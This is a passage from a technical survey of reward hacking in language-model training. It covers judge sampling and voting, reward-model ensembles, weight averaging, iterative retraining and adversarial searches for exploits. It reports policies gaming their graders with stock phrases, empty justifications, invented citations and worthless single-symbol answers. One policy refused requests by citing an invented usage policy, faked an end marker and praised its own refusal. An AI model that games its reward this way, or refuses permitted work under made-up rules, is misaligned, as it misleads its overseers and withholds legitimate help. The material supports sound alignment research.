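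Voting therefore restores much of the lead that an exploit had lost to random flips. In the earlier example, each verdict flipped with probability 0.2 and the exploit led by 0.18. A majority of five reduces the flip rate to about 0.06 and raises the lead to 0.27, close to the original 0.30. Voting also gives the policy a clearer signal about which honest answers are correct.

Haldar and Hockenmaier measured what voting does to accuracy on the task of checking summaries, using three verdicts from the same judge:

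| Judge | Average single run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Voting gained 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. Haldar and Hockenmaier also conclude that turning off sampling hurts accuracy, but the evidence for this is weak because the losses relative to a single sampled run were only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no larger than the standard deviation between runs for any judge.

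All these votes come from one model, so they can correct only mistakes that it makes less than half the time. Votes from different models can also correct mistakes that one of them makes consistently.

### Judges that reason before scoring

If a judge's reasoning makes its scores less repeatable but more accurate, the gain in accuracy may matter more. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared judges with and without written reasoning in training runs. They used a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. Some of the small judges gave only a score, while others first wrote out reasoning learned from the reference judge. They then trained three policies of four to eight billion parameters against these small judges.

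Every policy trained against a judge without reasoning eventually exploited it. Most reached the training judge's maximum score while their scores from the reference judge fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. With the reasoning judges, scores from both the training judge and the reference judge kept rising.

However, not all the policies were writing better answers. Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from a policy based on Llama-3.1-8B and found the same trick throughout. The model refused the request, citing a usage policy it had invented to forbid exactly that request. It then wrote a marker suggesting that the answer had ended and added a note praising the refusal as correct. The reference judge still gave these outputs high scores, even after several changes to its instructions targeted the trick.

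The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. The policy's scores from the reference judge had risen slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 updates and then much faster, which suggests that it took a long time to find the trick. The training judge sampled its reasoning at a temperature of 0.7 throughout, but the policy still learned a highly consistent exploit.

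The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from reasoning and how much from sampling, because the judges that reasoned also gave less repeatable scores. The reward was the judge's expected score, computed from the probabilities it gave to each possible score. A judge that writes no reasoning returns the same expected score each time, apart from rounding, but a reasoning judge's expected score depends on the reasoning it sampled.

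Other experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest that sampling alone offers little protection. They trained some reasoning judges without showing them the reference judge's reasoning. These judges also sampled their reasoning, but policies exploited them much as they did the judges without reasoning.

Policies exploited a judge that averaged 43 tokens of reasoning more severely than one that averaged 200, and the best results came from a judge that averaged 982. Longer reasoning gives a judge more chances to find a flaw, but it also gives the score more chances to vary, so this comparison can't separate the two effects either.

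A judge's agreement with the reference judge on a fixed set of answers didn't predict whether it would lead to the usual fall in the reference judge's scores. A judge without reasoning that received a rubric written by the reference judge reached an agreement of 89.7 out of 100, and the best reasoning judge reached 89.3, but only the judge with the rubric led to the fall.

### Randomness inside a scalar reward model

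Engineers can also make a scalar reward model random, for example by leaving dropout on during scoring, so that each forward pass gives a slightly different score. A random score used directly as the reward has the same limitation as a sampled verdict. *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) argues, for image generators, that the average score over all dropout patterns is itself a fixed function of the output and can have exploits of its own. According to the paper, this explains why earlier image generators still collapsed onto high-scoring images when researchers set dropout rates above 0.95 in the reward model.

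*Discretizing Reward Models* uses dropout differently, to identify which score differences are too small to trust. It estimates how much a score varies under dropout and groups outputs whose scores it can't reliably distinguish. All outputs in a group get the same reward, so a policy gains nothing from small differences between their scores.

The paper gives an example of why this could help. For the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", a Skywork reward model scored Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, at −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, at −19.3. Both answers are correct, but a policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer Djokovic.

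One test mixed a reward for following instructions with an irrelevant reward for style. Training on the original scores produced too much of the style and worsened instruction following, while training on grouped scores preserved it. On benchmarks of instruction following and mathematics, training on grouped scores from popular reward models was never significantly worse than training on the original scores and was often much better.

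This benefit comes from removing small differences rather than from making scores unpredictable. The paper proves that suitable groups can remove every false difference and keep every real one if the model's errors are smaller than half the gap between adjacent quality levels. The Wimbledon scores don't meet this condition. The same model gave Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year, −18.8, slightly more than Farah, so no score threshold can put both Farah and Djokovic above Sock. Dropout would also fail to reveal a strong preference for a stock phrase if the network gives the phrase a high score under nearly every dropout pattern.

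The models in *Diffusion Reward Models* produce random scores by design. They start from random noise and refine it in ten steps into a score that depends on the prompt and output. The randomness is meant to represent disagreement between people, so an output that divides opinion can score high on some runs and low on others. In an illustration with 100 scores for a single output, the scores formed several separate clusters. An ordinary scalar model gave the same score every time, and a sampled judge's scores stayed close to one value.

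The software averages 32 draws to obtain a reward, which removes most of the randomness. If the draws are independent, the standard deviation of the average is about 5.7 times smaller than that of one draw. Averaging also improved accuracy on the second version of RewardBench, from 56.5% with one draw to 65.6% with 32 for one diffusion model, and from 64.4% to 65.7% for another.

A policy trained with the first of these models scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for policies trained with two scalar models. This is a modest improvement in the final result, and the comparison doesn't show whether true quality fell while the reward rose. The paper says that the models could encourage reward hacking.

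The spread of the draws can still be useful because it indicates which scores are uncertain. When choosing the best of several answers, the researchers subtracted 0.4 standard deviations from each answer's average score, which penalized answers whose draws varied widely. This improved the choices by less than 0.4 percentage points in every setting they tried. The penalty could discourage a policy from writing text whose scores vary widely between draws, but it would do little against an exploit that scores high in nearly every draw.

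## What combining several reward models removes

An ensemble is a set of reward models with a rule that combines their scores into one. If all the members are frozen and the rule stays the same, the combined score is a fixed function of the prompt and the output. Grading the same text again gives the same score, apart from the rounding differences that also affect a single model. The benefit of an ensemble is that it can consistently lower the score of an exploit that some members score too highly but others don't.

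Training software can make the score from an ensemble of reward models random by picking one member at random to score each output. The expected score is the mean of the members' scores, so the average update is the same as if the software had averaged all the scores, provided it doesn't use GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

### Three rules applied to three models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three rules for combining the scores R₁ to R_k of k models:

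- mean: M = (R₁ + … + R_k) / k
- minimum: the lowest of R₁, …, R_k
- variance penalty: M − λV, where V is the average of (Rᵢ − M)² over the k models

The constant λ sets how much disagreement among the models lowers the score. The table applies the rules to invented scores, with λ = 0.5.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
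| Exploit of model 1 | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 |
| Exploit shared by all | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks the exploit of model 1 above the honest answer, because one very high score outweighs two low ones. The minimum and the variance penalty, for any λ above about 0.044, both rank the honest answer higher. But every rule scores the shared exploit about a full point above the honest answer. The variance penalty can't prevent this, because the models' scores for the shared exploit are as close together as their scores for the honest answer.

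Drawing a member at random can give a different result from taking the mean if GRPO divides by the standard deviation. In a group of one honest answer and one exploit of model 1, the higher-scoring answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1. The exploit scores higher only when the software draws model 1 to grade it, which happens a third of the time. It therefore gets −1 more often than +1, and the policy learns to avoid it. The shared exploit gets +1 whichever member the software draws.

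Taking the minimum means that a good answer scores low if any one model underrates it. Suppose three pass-or-fail graders each independently accept 20% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones. If all three must accept, only 0.8% of wrong answers get through, but 27% of correct ones fail. J, the factor that scales learning under random errors, barely improves, from 0.70 to 0.72. A majority vote accepts 10.4% of wrong answers and rejects 2.8% of correct ones, which raises J to 0.87. The minimum is therefore a poor choice against random errors and makes more sense against a policy that finds and repeats false positives. A test suite also takes the minimum, since a program has to pass every test.

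Taking the minimum also requires scores on a common scale, which ordinary training doesn't provide. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so one model can score every answer to a prompt higher than an equally good model does. If model 1 scored everything in the table ten points lower, the minimum would always be model 1's score. The honest answer would get −8.0 and the exploit of model 1 would get −4.0, so the rule would pick the exploit. The mean avoids this problem because every output's mean score would fall by the same 3.3 points. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, solve the problem by adding a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each preference pair towards zero.

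### Five models with different random seeds

Coste and colleagues tested the rules with Gao and colleagues' gold-model design. Their gold model had seven billion parameters, and the reward models trained on its labels were much smaller. Each ensemble had five members trained on identical data, differing only in the random seed, which set the starting weights of the last layer and the order of the examples. In some experiments the researchers also flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

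They first used best-of-n sampling, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With correct labels, all three rules raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single model. With flipped labels, the gain was up to about 75%. The gold score never fell when the rule was the minimum or the variance penalty, but it eventually fell when the rule was the mean and labels were flipped.

In reinforcement learning, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced the fall but removed it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01. With a single reward model, preventing the fall required a KL penalty 20 times as large, which also limited the policy's improvement.

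The researchers also tracked how much the five models disagreed about the policy's outputs. With flipped labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when the policy trained on the mean, but only by about 20% when it trained with a variance penalty. A policy that trains on the mean therefore seems to move towards outputs that some of the models overrate, like the exploit of model 1 in the table.

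These results may make ensembles look better than they are, because the flipped labels were random. Random flips don't consistently favour any phrase or format, so they can't teach all five models the same bad preference. If human annotators tend to choose longer answers, for example, all five models can learn to prefer length.

### What different pretraining adds

Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and more varied ensembles. They trained T5, an older language model, from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model five times for each task, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries that agree with a news article.

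On new examples similar to the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points or less. But when two models with different pretraining seeds each chose the best of 16 outputs, they chose differently more than half the time on both the Reddit and the assistant task. Models that shared their pretraining with the model that chose an output scored that output higher than other models did, so they were less likely to detect a bad choice.

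Ensembles of models with different pretraining also chose better outputs. On the Reddit task, summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the original policy's summaries on 85.3% of prompts, on average. Averaging the scores of five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3%, and averaging the scores of five with different pretraining raised it to 90%.

The evaluator in that comparison was a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data, so it may have shared some of the ensemble's errors. A separate language model, PaLM 2, also rated the ensembles above single models. But in the reinforcement learning runs, PaLM 2's ratings showed quality falling in more cases than the T5 evaluator's did as the policy moved further from its starting point.

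Eisenstein and colleagues found only small differences between the rules for combining reward models. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives. Coste and colleagues, however, found the mean the least safe. The studies used different labels, models and training procedures, so the reason for the disagreement isn't clear.

### The exploits that survived

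Even the ensembles with different pretraining had exploits that worked on all or most of their members. Eisenstein and colleagues identified five habits that policies picked up whether they trained against the ensemble or against its individual members:

- On the assistant task, about half of the answers came to contain lists.
- On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length, and the longest passage they shared with the original post also doubled.
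- On the news task, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

Leaving out numbers is an easy way to avoid contradicting an article. The lists are harder to explain. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were formatted as lists, and these were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, so the labels didn't visibly favour them. Yet the ensemble and three of its five members drove the policy towards lists. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases, but can all make the same mistake on text far from their training data. Since a policy's outputs move away from that data during training, disagreement may be lowest where the reward is wrong.

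### Averaging weights instead of scores

Running five reward models takes about five times as much computation as running one. Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, avoid this by averaging the models' weights into a single frozen model that takes no more computation to run than one of them. This works only if the members start from the same pretrained model, because otherwise their weights don't correspond closely enough to average. Weight averaging therefore can't use the varied pretraining that helped Eisenstein and colleagues. Ramé and colleagues instead vary the order of the data, the training settings and the stage of fine-tuning from which each reward model starts.

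They also argue that weight averaging suppresses individual quirks more strongly than score averaging. In their simplified mathematical model, if each member learns a feature with probability p, a large ensemble that averages scores gives the feature a weight of p, while a model with averaged weights gives it p². A quirk that 20% of members learn would have a weight of 0.2 with score averaging and 0.04 with weight averaging. A feature that every member learns has a weight of 1 with either method.

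An experiment with 25% of the labels flipped supports the first half of this argument. The model with averaged weights reproduced fewer of the wrong labels than an ensemble that averaged scores, and it was more accurate on summaries from new policies.

In reinforcement learning, a policy trained against an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons with a policy trained against the best single one. The same language model labelled the training data and judged the comparisons, so they wouldn't reveal errors in that model's preferences. Averaging ten reward models delayed the fall in quality but didn't raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model in the average mainly rewarded length, the averaged model probably would too.

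Fu and Xue (2025), in *UMM-RM*, merge parts of one model instead of several complete models. They make eight copies, called experts, of some of a language model's layers. One expert processes every token, and a small network chooses which of the other seven to use for each token. After training the model on preference data, they average the experts' weights to get an ordinary reward model. In tests on TinyLlama, a small language model, training against the better versions of this merged model generally gave higher gold scores than training against a weight average of three models or a four-model ensemble with any of the three rules.

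The gold scores still fell after their peak, though they stayed well above those from an ordinary reward model. It isn't clear that merging caused the improvement. In the version that used six of the seven optional experts for each token, the gold score peaked higher with the merged model but then declined, while with the unmerged model it generally kept rising. The gold model was also trained on the same human preference data as the reward models, so both scores could rise together if a policy exploited a bias in that data.

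### Evaluators from different companies

Models from different companies should share fewer errors than copies of one model. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, combined models from different companies on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They showed each solution to an evaluator and asked whether the answer was correct. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave "Yes", so grading involved no sampling.

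At first the policy, Qwen3-4B-Base, evaluated its own solutions, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. In much longer runs, the reward kept rising but accuracy fell sharply. The policy had learned to repeat its final answer and to write empty justifications such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators, which were the policy itself and frozen models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy again collapsed late in training. The policy had learned stock patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators accepted even when the solution was wrong.

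Averaging logarithms penalizes a single low score more than averaging probabilities does, which makes this failure more striking. If three evaluators assign an exploit a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth assigns it 1%, the average probability is 0.75, but the average logarithm is −1.16. An honest answer that all four rate at 50% scores higher, at −0.69. One very low probability could therefore have been enough to make an exploit score worse than an honest answer, so the policy probably found text to which none of the evaluators assigned a very low probability.

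One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, which changed during training, so this ensemble wasn't completely frozen. That probably made little difference, because in a separate comparison a frozen copy of the policy worked about as well as the changing one.

Giving the evaluator some correct answers worked better than adding evaluators. When the policy evaluated itself but saw the correct answers for 10% of the problems, accuracy stayed stable, but it fell slightly when the policy saw them for 1%.

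### How many independent votes a panel contains

The benefit of an ensemble depends on how strongly its members' errors are correlated. Suppose n models each make errors with variance σ², and the correlation between any two models' errors is r. The variance of their average error is

σ² · (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

For independent errors r is zero, and this becomes σ²/n. The n models are therefore worth

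n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent ones. If r = 1, the whole ensemble is worth one model. For any r above zero, the value can never exceed 1/r, however many models the ensemble has.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula to nine language models from seven companies, acting as judges. The judges answered 1,000 questions from each of four datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, they said whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two answers. For the first three datasets, Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people.

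On MNLI, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above about 2.6. The table compares the accuracy of a majority vote with the accuracy of the best single judge, and with the accuracy predicted for judges with the same error rates but independent errors.

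| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The best single judge did about as well as the panel or better on every dataset, but identifying that judge required knowing the correct answers. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

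Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But on the 179 MNLI questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes.

Choosing judges from different companies helped very little. The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same company and 0.39 between judges from different companies. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Sampling the verdicts at a temperature of 0.5 left the number of effective votes almost unchanged, and asking the judges to reason first lowered it to 1.94.

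Kohli also tried more elaborate ways of combining the votes, weighting judges by their accuracy and estimating each judge's typical mistakes. The methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and the prediction for independent judges.

The same formula limits what averaging can do for reward models. If r = 0.4, even an infinitely large ensemble keeps 40% of a single model's error variance. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a reward model's scores are close enough to the true reward, improvements from training against it carry over to the true reward, and uses this to explain why averaging several models helps. But the proof measures closeness by the average error over the original policy's outputs, and that error can be small even if the ensemble badly overrates a phrase that the original policy almost never writes.

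The number of effective votes measured on a fixed set of questions can overstate how well an ensemble will resist exploitation by a policy in training. For example, if nine graders make independent errors on ordinary text but all overrate one rare phrase, they count as nine effective votes on a test set without the phrase, but as little more than one once a policy has learned to write it.

Gupta and Joshi cite a study of exploits like this, which gave LLM judges worthless answers that contained only a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock phrase for starting a piece of reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 66.8% and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. If these rates apply to the same set of answers, a majority vote of the three judges would accept at least 47% of them, because the answers Llama and Qwen accept must overlap by at least that much. Requiring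 all three to agree would let through at most 14.6%, the strictest judge's rate. Under that rule, adding one judge that resists an exploit can help more than adding several that don't.

Kohli measured judges on fixed classification questions and didn't train a policy against them. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may make less similar mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite another method of combining judges, which estimates the shared causes of their errors. It beat majority voting on most benchmarks and stopped two of the worthless answers from passing, but Gupta and Joshi report that nobody has tested it in reinforcement learning.

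## What retraining the reward model removes

If every member of an ensemble overrates the same phrase, no rule for combining their scores will reveal the mistake, but new labels can. When people mark down answers that contain the phrase, a reward model trained on their labels can learn to score it lower. Developers who train a policy for a long time therefore often replace the reward model along the way. Each new version is frozen until the next update, so a policy can exploit its mistakes too.

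### One turn of the cycle

The developers train the policy against version one of the reward model, then pause and collect new outputs from the policy. People, or a grader the developers trust more than the reward model, label these outputs. The developers fit version two to the new labels, usually together with older ones, and resume training the policy against it. The same output therefore gets the same score throughout a round of training, but its score can change in the next round.

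The new outputs matter because training has moved the policy towards answers unlike the ones that version one learned from.

Retraining removes an exploit from the reward model only if the new data contain examples of it labeled as worse. Suppose a simple reward model adds up points for three features. In its training data, people preferred a correct answer to a wrong one in 73 of 100 pairs, an answer with a confident closing line to one without in 88 of 100, and an answer with a citation to one without in 82 of 100. If each pair differs in only one feature, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when each feature is worth the logarithm of the odds that people preferred the answer with it. That gives ln(73/27) = 1.0 for correctness, ln(88/12) = 2.0 for the closing line and ln(82/18) = 1.5 for the citation.

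The policy often writes closing lines but almost never cites anything, so in round one it learns to end every answer, even the wrong ones, with a confident line. The developers then collect 300 pairs of answers that differ only in the closing line, and people now prefer the answer without it in 270 of them. Over all 400 pairs, people prefer the answer with the line in 118, so version two of the reward model gives the line a value of ln(118/282) ≈ −0.9. No new pair contains a citation, so the value of a citation doesn't change.

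| Answer | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, plain | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wrong, with a confident closing line | 2.0 | −0.9 |
| Wrong, with an invented citation | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In round two the closing line lowers the policy's score, but a wrong answer with an invented citation still scores higher than a plain correct one. If the policy starts to write citations, it can learn to invent them. Version three of the reward model will correct this only if the people labelling the answers look the citations up. If they don't, they may prefer answers with invented citations, and version three would then score those answers even higher.

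The effect of retraining also depends on which answers are paired. If both answers in a pair end with the same line, the points the reward model gives that line cancel in the Bradley-Terry loss. Once a policy writes the line every time, comparing its new outputs only with one another provides no direct evidence about the line. The developers would need to include some answers without it, or label each answer right or wrong on its own. The cancellation would be less exact in a real network, which doesn't simply add up features.

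### Four rounds of retraining

Gao and colleagues extended their formula for reinforcement learning to this cycle. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round, and that the distances d covered in each round add up. If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, the final gold score is

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k. With the earlier values of α = 1 and β = 0.5, one round reaches its peak of 1.36 at a distance of 2.7. Over the same total distance, a second round would add 0.94, a third 0.55 and a fourth 0.39. The formula leaves α unchanged, so retraining would not recover what the policy loses to errors unrelated to quality. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to fail beyond some number of rounds, because each round would cover too short a distance.

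Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the cycle for four rounds, usually with eight random seeds. A gold model with seven billion parameters stood in for human labellers. In each round, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model chose the better one, and a new reward model with 70 million parameters learned from those choices.

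The most reliable procedure trained each reward model on all the labels collected so far and restarted the policy from its original weights every round. The gap between the reward model's scores and the gold scores narrowed from round to round, but within each round it widened once the policy had moved far enough from its starting point. Most procedures gained little after three rounds, and all of them still showed some overoptimization after four.

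Even so, policies did much better in round four than in round one. In round one, the gold score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the original policy passed about 200. In round four, policies restarted from the original weights kept a positive gold score at similar divergences.

Restarting mattered because correcting the reward model doesn't undo what the policy has already learned. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued training the previous round's policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Long training had made the policy's outputs less varied, so it had fewer alternatives to learn from. Restarting each round from a mixture of old and new weights worked better on average but didn't rescue the worst runs.

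The gold model's labels were free and perfectly consistent. Human labellers make mistakes, and a reward model retrained on their labels each round gets closer to their judgments, including the mistaken ones.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) also retrained a reward model and a policy over three rounds, this time for an agent that carries out tasks step by step. The agent's success rate improved over the rounds, but it could still exploit the reward model within a round. With a reward model trained on 10,000 attempts, the reward kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. The researchers tried several reward models trained on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose during training.

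### Updating the reward model at every step

A round can be as short as a single training step. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, introduced a method called PRIME that updates a reward model on each new batch of the policy's outputs. The reward model is a second language model that starts as a copy of the initial policy. Its score for an output y is

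r(y) = β log(π_φ(y) / π_ref(y))

where π_φ(y) is the probability that the reward model gives the output, π_ref(y) is the probability from a copy that never changes, and β is a constant that sets the scale, unrelated to Gao and colleagues' β. The logarithm is a sum over tokens, so the same formula gives a reward for each token.

The labels come from a program that compares mathematical answers with a reference or runs tests on code. At each training step, the software draws four outputs for each of 256 prompts and the program grades them. The update then raises the reward model's scores for correct outputs and lowers them for wrong ones, without needing labels for individual steps of a solution.

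To see what the updates contributed, the researchers compared a frozen reward model with one that started from the same weights and kept learning. They measured how well each distinguished the policy's correct outputs from its wrong ones. The frozen model's accuracy started high and gradually fell as the policy changed, while the updated model's accuracy rose. The policy trained with the updated model also did better on tests.

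A reward model that started with no reward training, and so initially gave every token a reward of zero, did better still. Cui and colleagues suspect it helped that the reward model and the policy started from the same weights, and that the reward model was trained only on the policy's own outputs. After 240 steps, the policy trained with this version of PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks, compared with 36.9% for one trained on the checking program's rewards alone.

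All these runs also added the program's verdict to the reward, so none of them shows how far a policy would go wrong if trained against the frozen model alone. Also, if the program accepts a wrong answer, the next update trains the reward model to accept it too.

A correct final answer doesn't show that every step was sound. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) credits PRIME with efficient updates, but argues that such rewards need to reflect the quality of individual steps more accurately.

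### Searching for exploits before the policy finds them

Developers don't have to wait for the policy to find an exploit. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, trained a separate language model to look for them. Their method, Adv-RM, uses two reward models, the target R₁ and a second model R₂. The searching model earns

R₁ − λR₂

for any answer that the target scores above a threshold, where λ is between 8 and 12. It therefore learns to write answers that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes.

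The searches found a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt. One of Nvidia's models rewarded long answers with gibberish in the middle, and another rewarded text without punctuation. When people compared the answers found this way with ordinary ones, they agreed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

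To correct a reward model, the researchers added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, ranking an ordinary answer above a discovered exploit in each. They then trained a new model from scratch and searched for exploits again. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Policies trained against the corrected model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary one. In a simulated setting, their peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was that quality declined later and by less.

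A failed search doesn't prove that the exploits are gone. With λ = 10, an answer that scores 1 from the target and −2 from the second model earns 21, while an answer that both models score 1 earns −9. The search therefore steers away from mistakes that the two models share, which an ensemble can't detect either. People don't check the labels, because Bukharin and colleagues assume that an answer is bad if the models disagree strongly about it. In a simulation, the correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.70 among the discovered answers but only −0.05 among ordinary ones.

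Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Reward Models Can Improve Themselves*, look for good answers that a reward model underrates and bad answers that it overrates. Their method, REFORM, steers a well-behaved language model towards tokens with a lower reward, which often produces the first kind of answer. It produces the second kind by steering a badly behaved model towards tokens with a higher reward. The researchers did this for 5% of the training pairs, kept the answers that the reward model ranked in the wrong order, and retrained the reward model with them.

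Pathmanathan and Huang then tested the new model on answers with padding, repetition, misspellings or capital letters. On average these changes misled it less often than they misled the original model, although it did slightly worse with capital letters. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. They don't claim to find every kind of failure.

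The same approach works, up to a point, on judges that give verdicts. Gupta and Joshi describe a study that searched for short strings that made a judge accept wrong answers, then fine-tuned the judge to reject them. Over ten training runs, the average number of wrong answers accepted fell from 655 to 42. The median fell only from 168 to 40, so a few very bad runs account for much of the drop in the average. Fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses that such answers had caused on two datasets. But a new search against the fine-tuned judges still found strings that they accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time.

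### Editing the output layer

Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, correct a scalar reward model by changing only w, the output weights in its score wᵀh. They start with pairs in which the model preferred an answer with a known trick, such as a made-up legal authority, to a sound answer. For each type of trick, they subtract the hidden state of the sound answer from that of the deceptive one and average the differences. The average points in the direction that the trick moves the hidden state. The new weights are

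w_new = w − αPw

where Pw is the part of w that lies along these directions, and α sets the strength of the edit.

Suppose a sound answer has the hidden state (1, 0), a deceptive one has (1, 2), and the weights w are (2, 1.5). The sound answer scores 2 and the deceptive one scores 5, so the deception adds three points. The edit multiplies those added points by 1 − α. With α = 1, the weights become (2, 0) and both answers score 2. With α = 1.25, the weights become (2, −0.375) and the deceptive answer's score falls to 1.25. The model therefore penalises the deception only when α exceeds 1. The researchers chose α separately for each of eight reward models, and every value was between 1.10 and 2.50.

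On the types of trick it targeted, the edit added an average of more than 20 percentage points to the share of pairs in which the models preferred the sound answer. It also did better than fine-tuning on the same examples. On other types of trick, three of the eight models got worse by up to 1.9 points.

The edit needs no training, but it needs labelled examples of the trick, and its directions may not cover a trick for which nobody has collected examples. The researchers didn't train a policy against the edited models. A policy trained that way could learn to produce other features that the new weights overrate, and those weights would also be fixed.

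### Changing the grader without correcting it

If change alone protected a grader, alternating between two graders should help even if one never improves. Egashira and colleagues tested this in arithmetic experiments by sometimes replacing the faulty grader with a correct one. Using the correct grader on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays. That rate only slowed collapses, and preventing them took the correct grader on every second step.

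Even then, the policy usually kept writing the phrase that the faulty grader rewarded, and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. Every answer then scored 1 on the steps that used the faulty grader, so the policy learned only from the steps that used the correct one. The correct grader did not penalize right answers for containing the phrase, so the phrase remained.

Experiments in which a model grades itself test the effect of changing the grader when no correct grader is available. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that rewarded a policy for self-certainty, a measure of how confident a model is in the text. The policy exploited a frozen scorer after about 100 steps, while a scorer that changed along with the policy held up for 150 steps. But in longer runs by two other groups, training with self-certainty collapsed.

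One of those groups studied several rewards that a model computes from its own outputs, and found that all of them eventually led to collapse, by roughly 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, the policy earned a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. The reward's accuracy fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

These scorers change constantly, but the changes add no information from outside the model. If the policy becomes confident in a wrong answer, a scorer that copies the policy becomes confident in it too. PRIME's reward model also changes at every step, but it learns from reference answers and tests that the policy didn't write.

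### What retraining costs

The main drawback is that someone has to produce fresh labels for every round, though choosing carefully which outputs to label can reduce the number needed. In another study that Gupta and Joshi cite, labels for 20% of the problems kept a self-graded policy from collapsing when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

Methods that avoid human labels use more computing time instead. Adv-RM took 672 GPU hours for two rounds, compared with 224 for ordinary training. PRIME's updates lengthened each training step from 531 to 680 seconds.

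A new version can also lose earlier corrections. Suppose the policy in the earlier example stops writing confident closing lines during round two. The next batch of outputs then contains none, so a version three trained only on that batch has no evidence against them. It may overrate them again, and the policy can go back to writing them.

Keeping the old labels guards against this, which is one reason training on all the labels, old and new, worked best for Wolf and colleagues. When they instead drew a fixed number of labels from all rounds, the results were only slightly better than with the newest labels alone, so much of the benefit may have come from having more data rather than from keeping labels on old exploits. Too many examples of one kind can also make policies worse. This happened to Bukharin and colleagues when they added many more than 1,000 discovered exploits.

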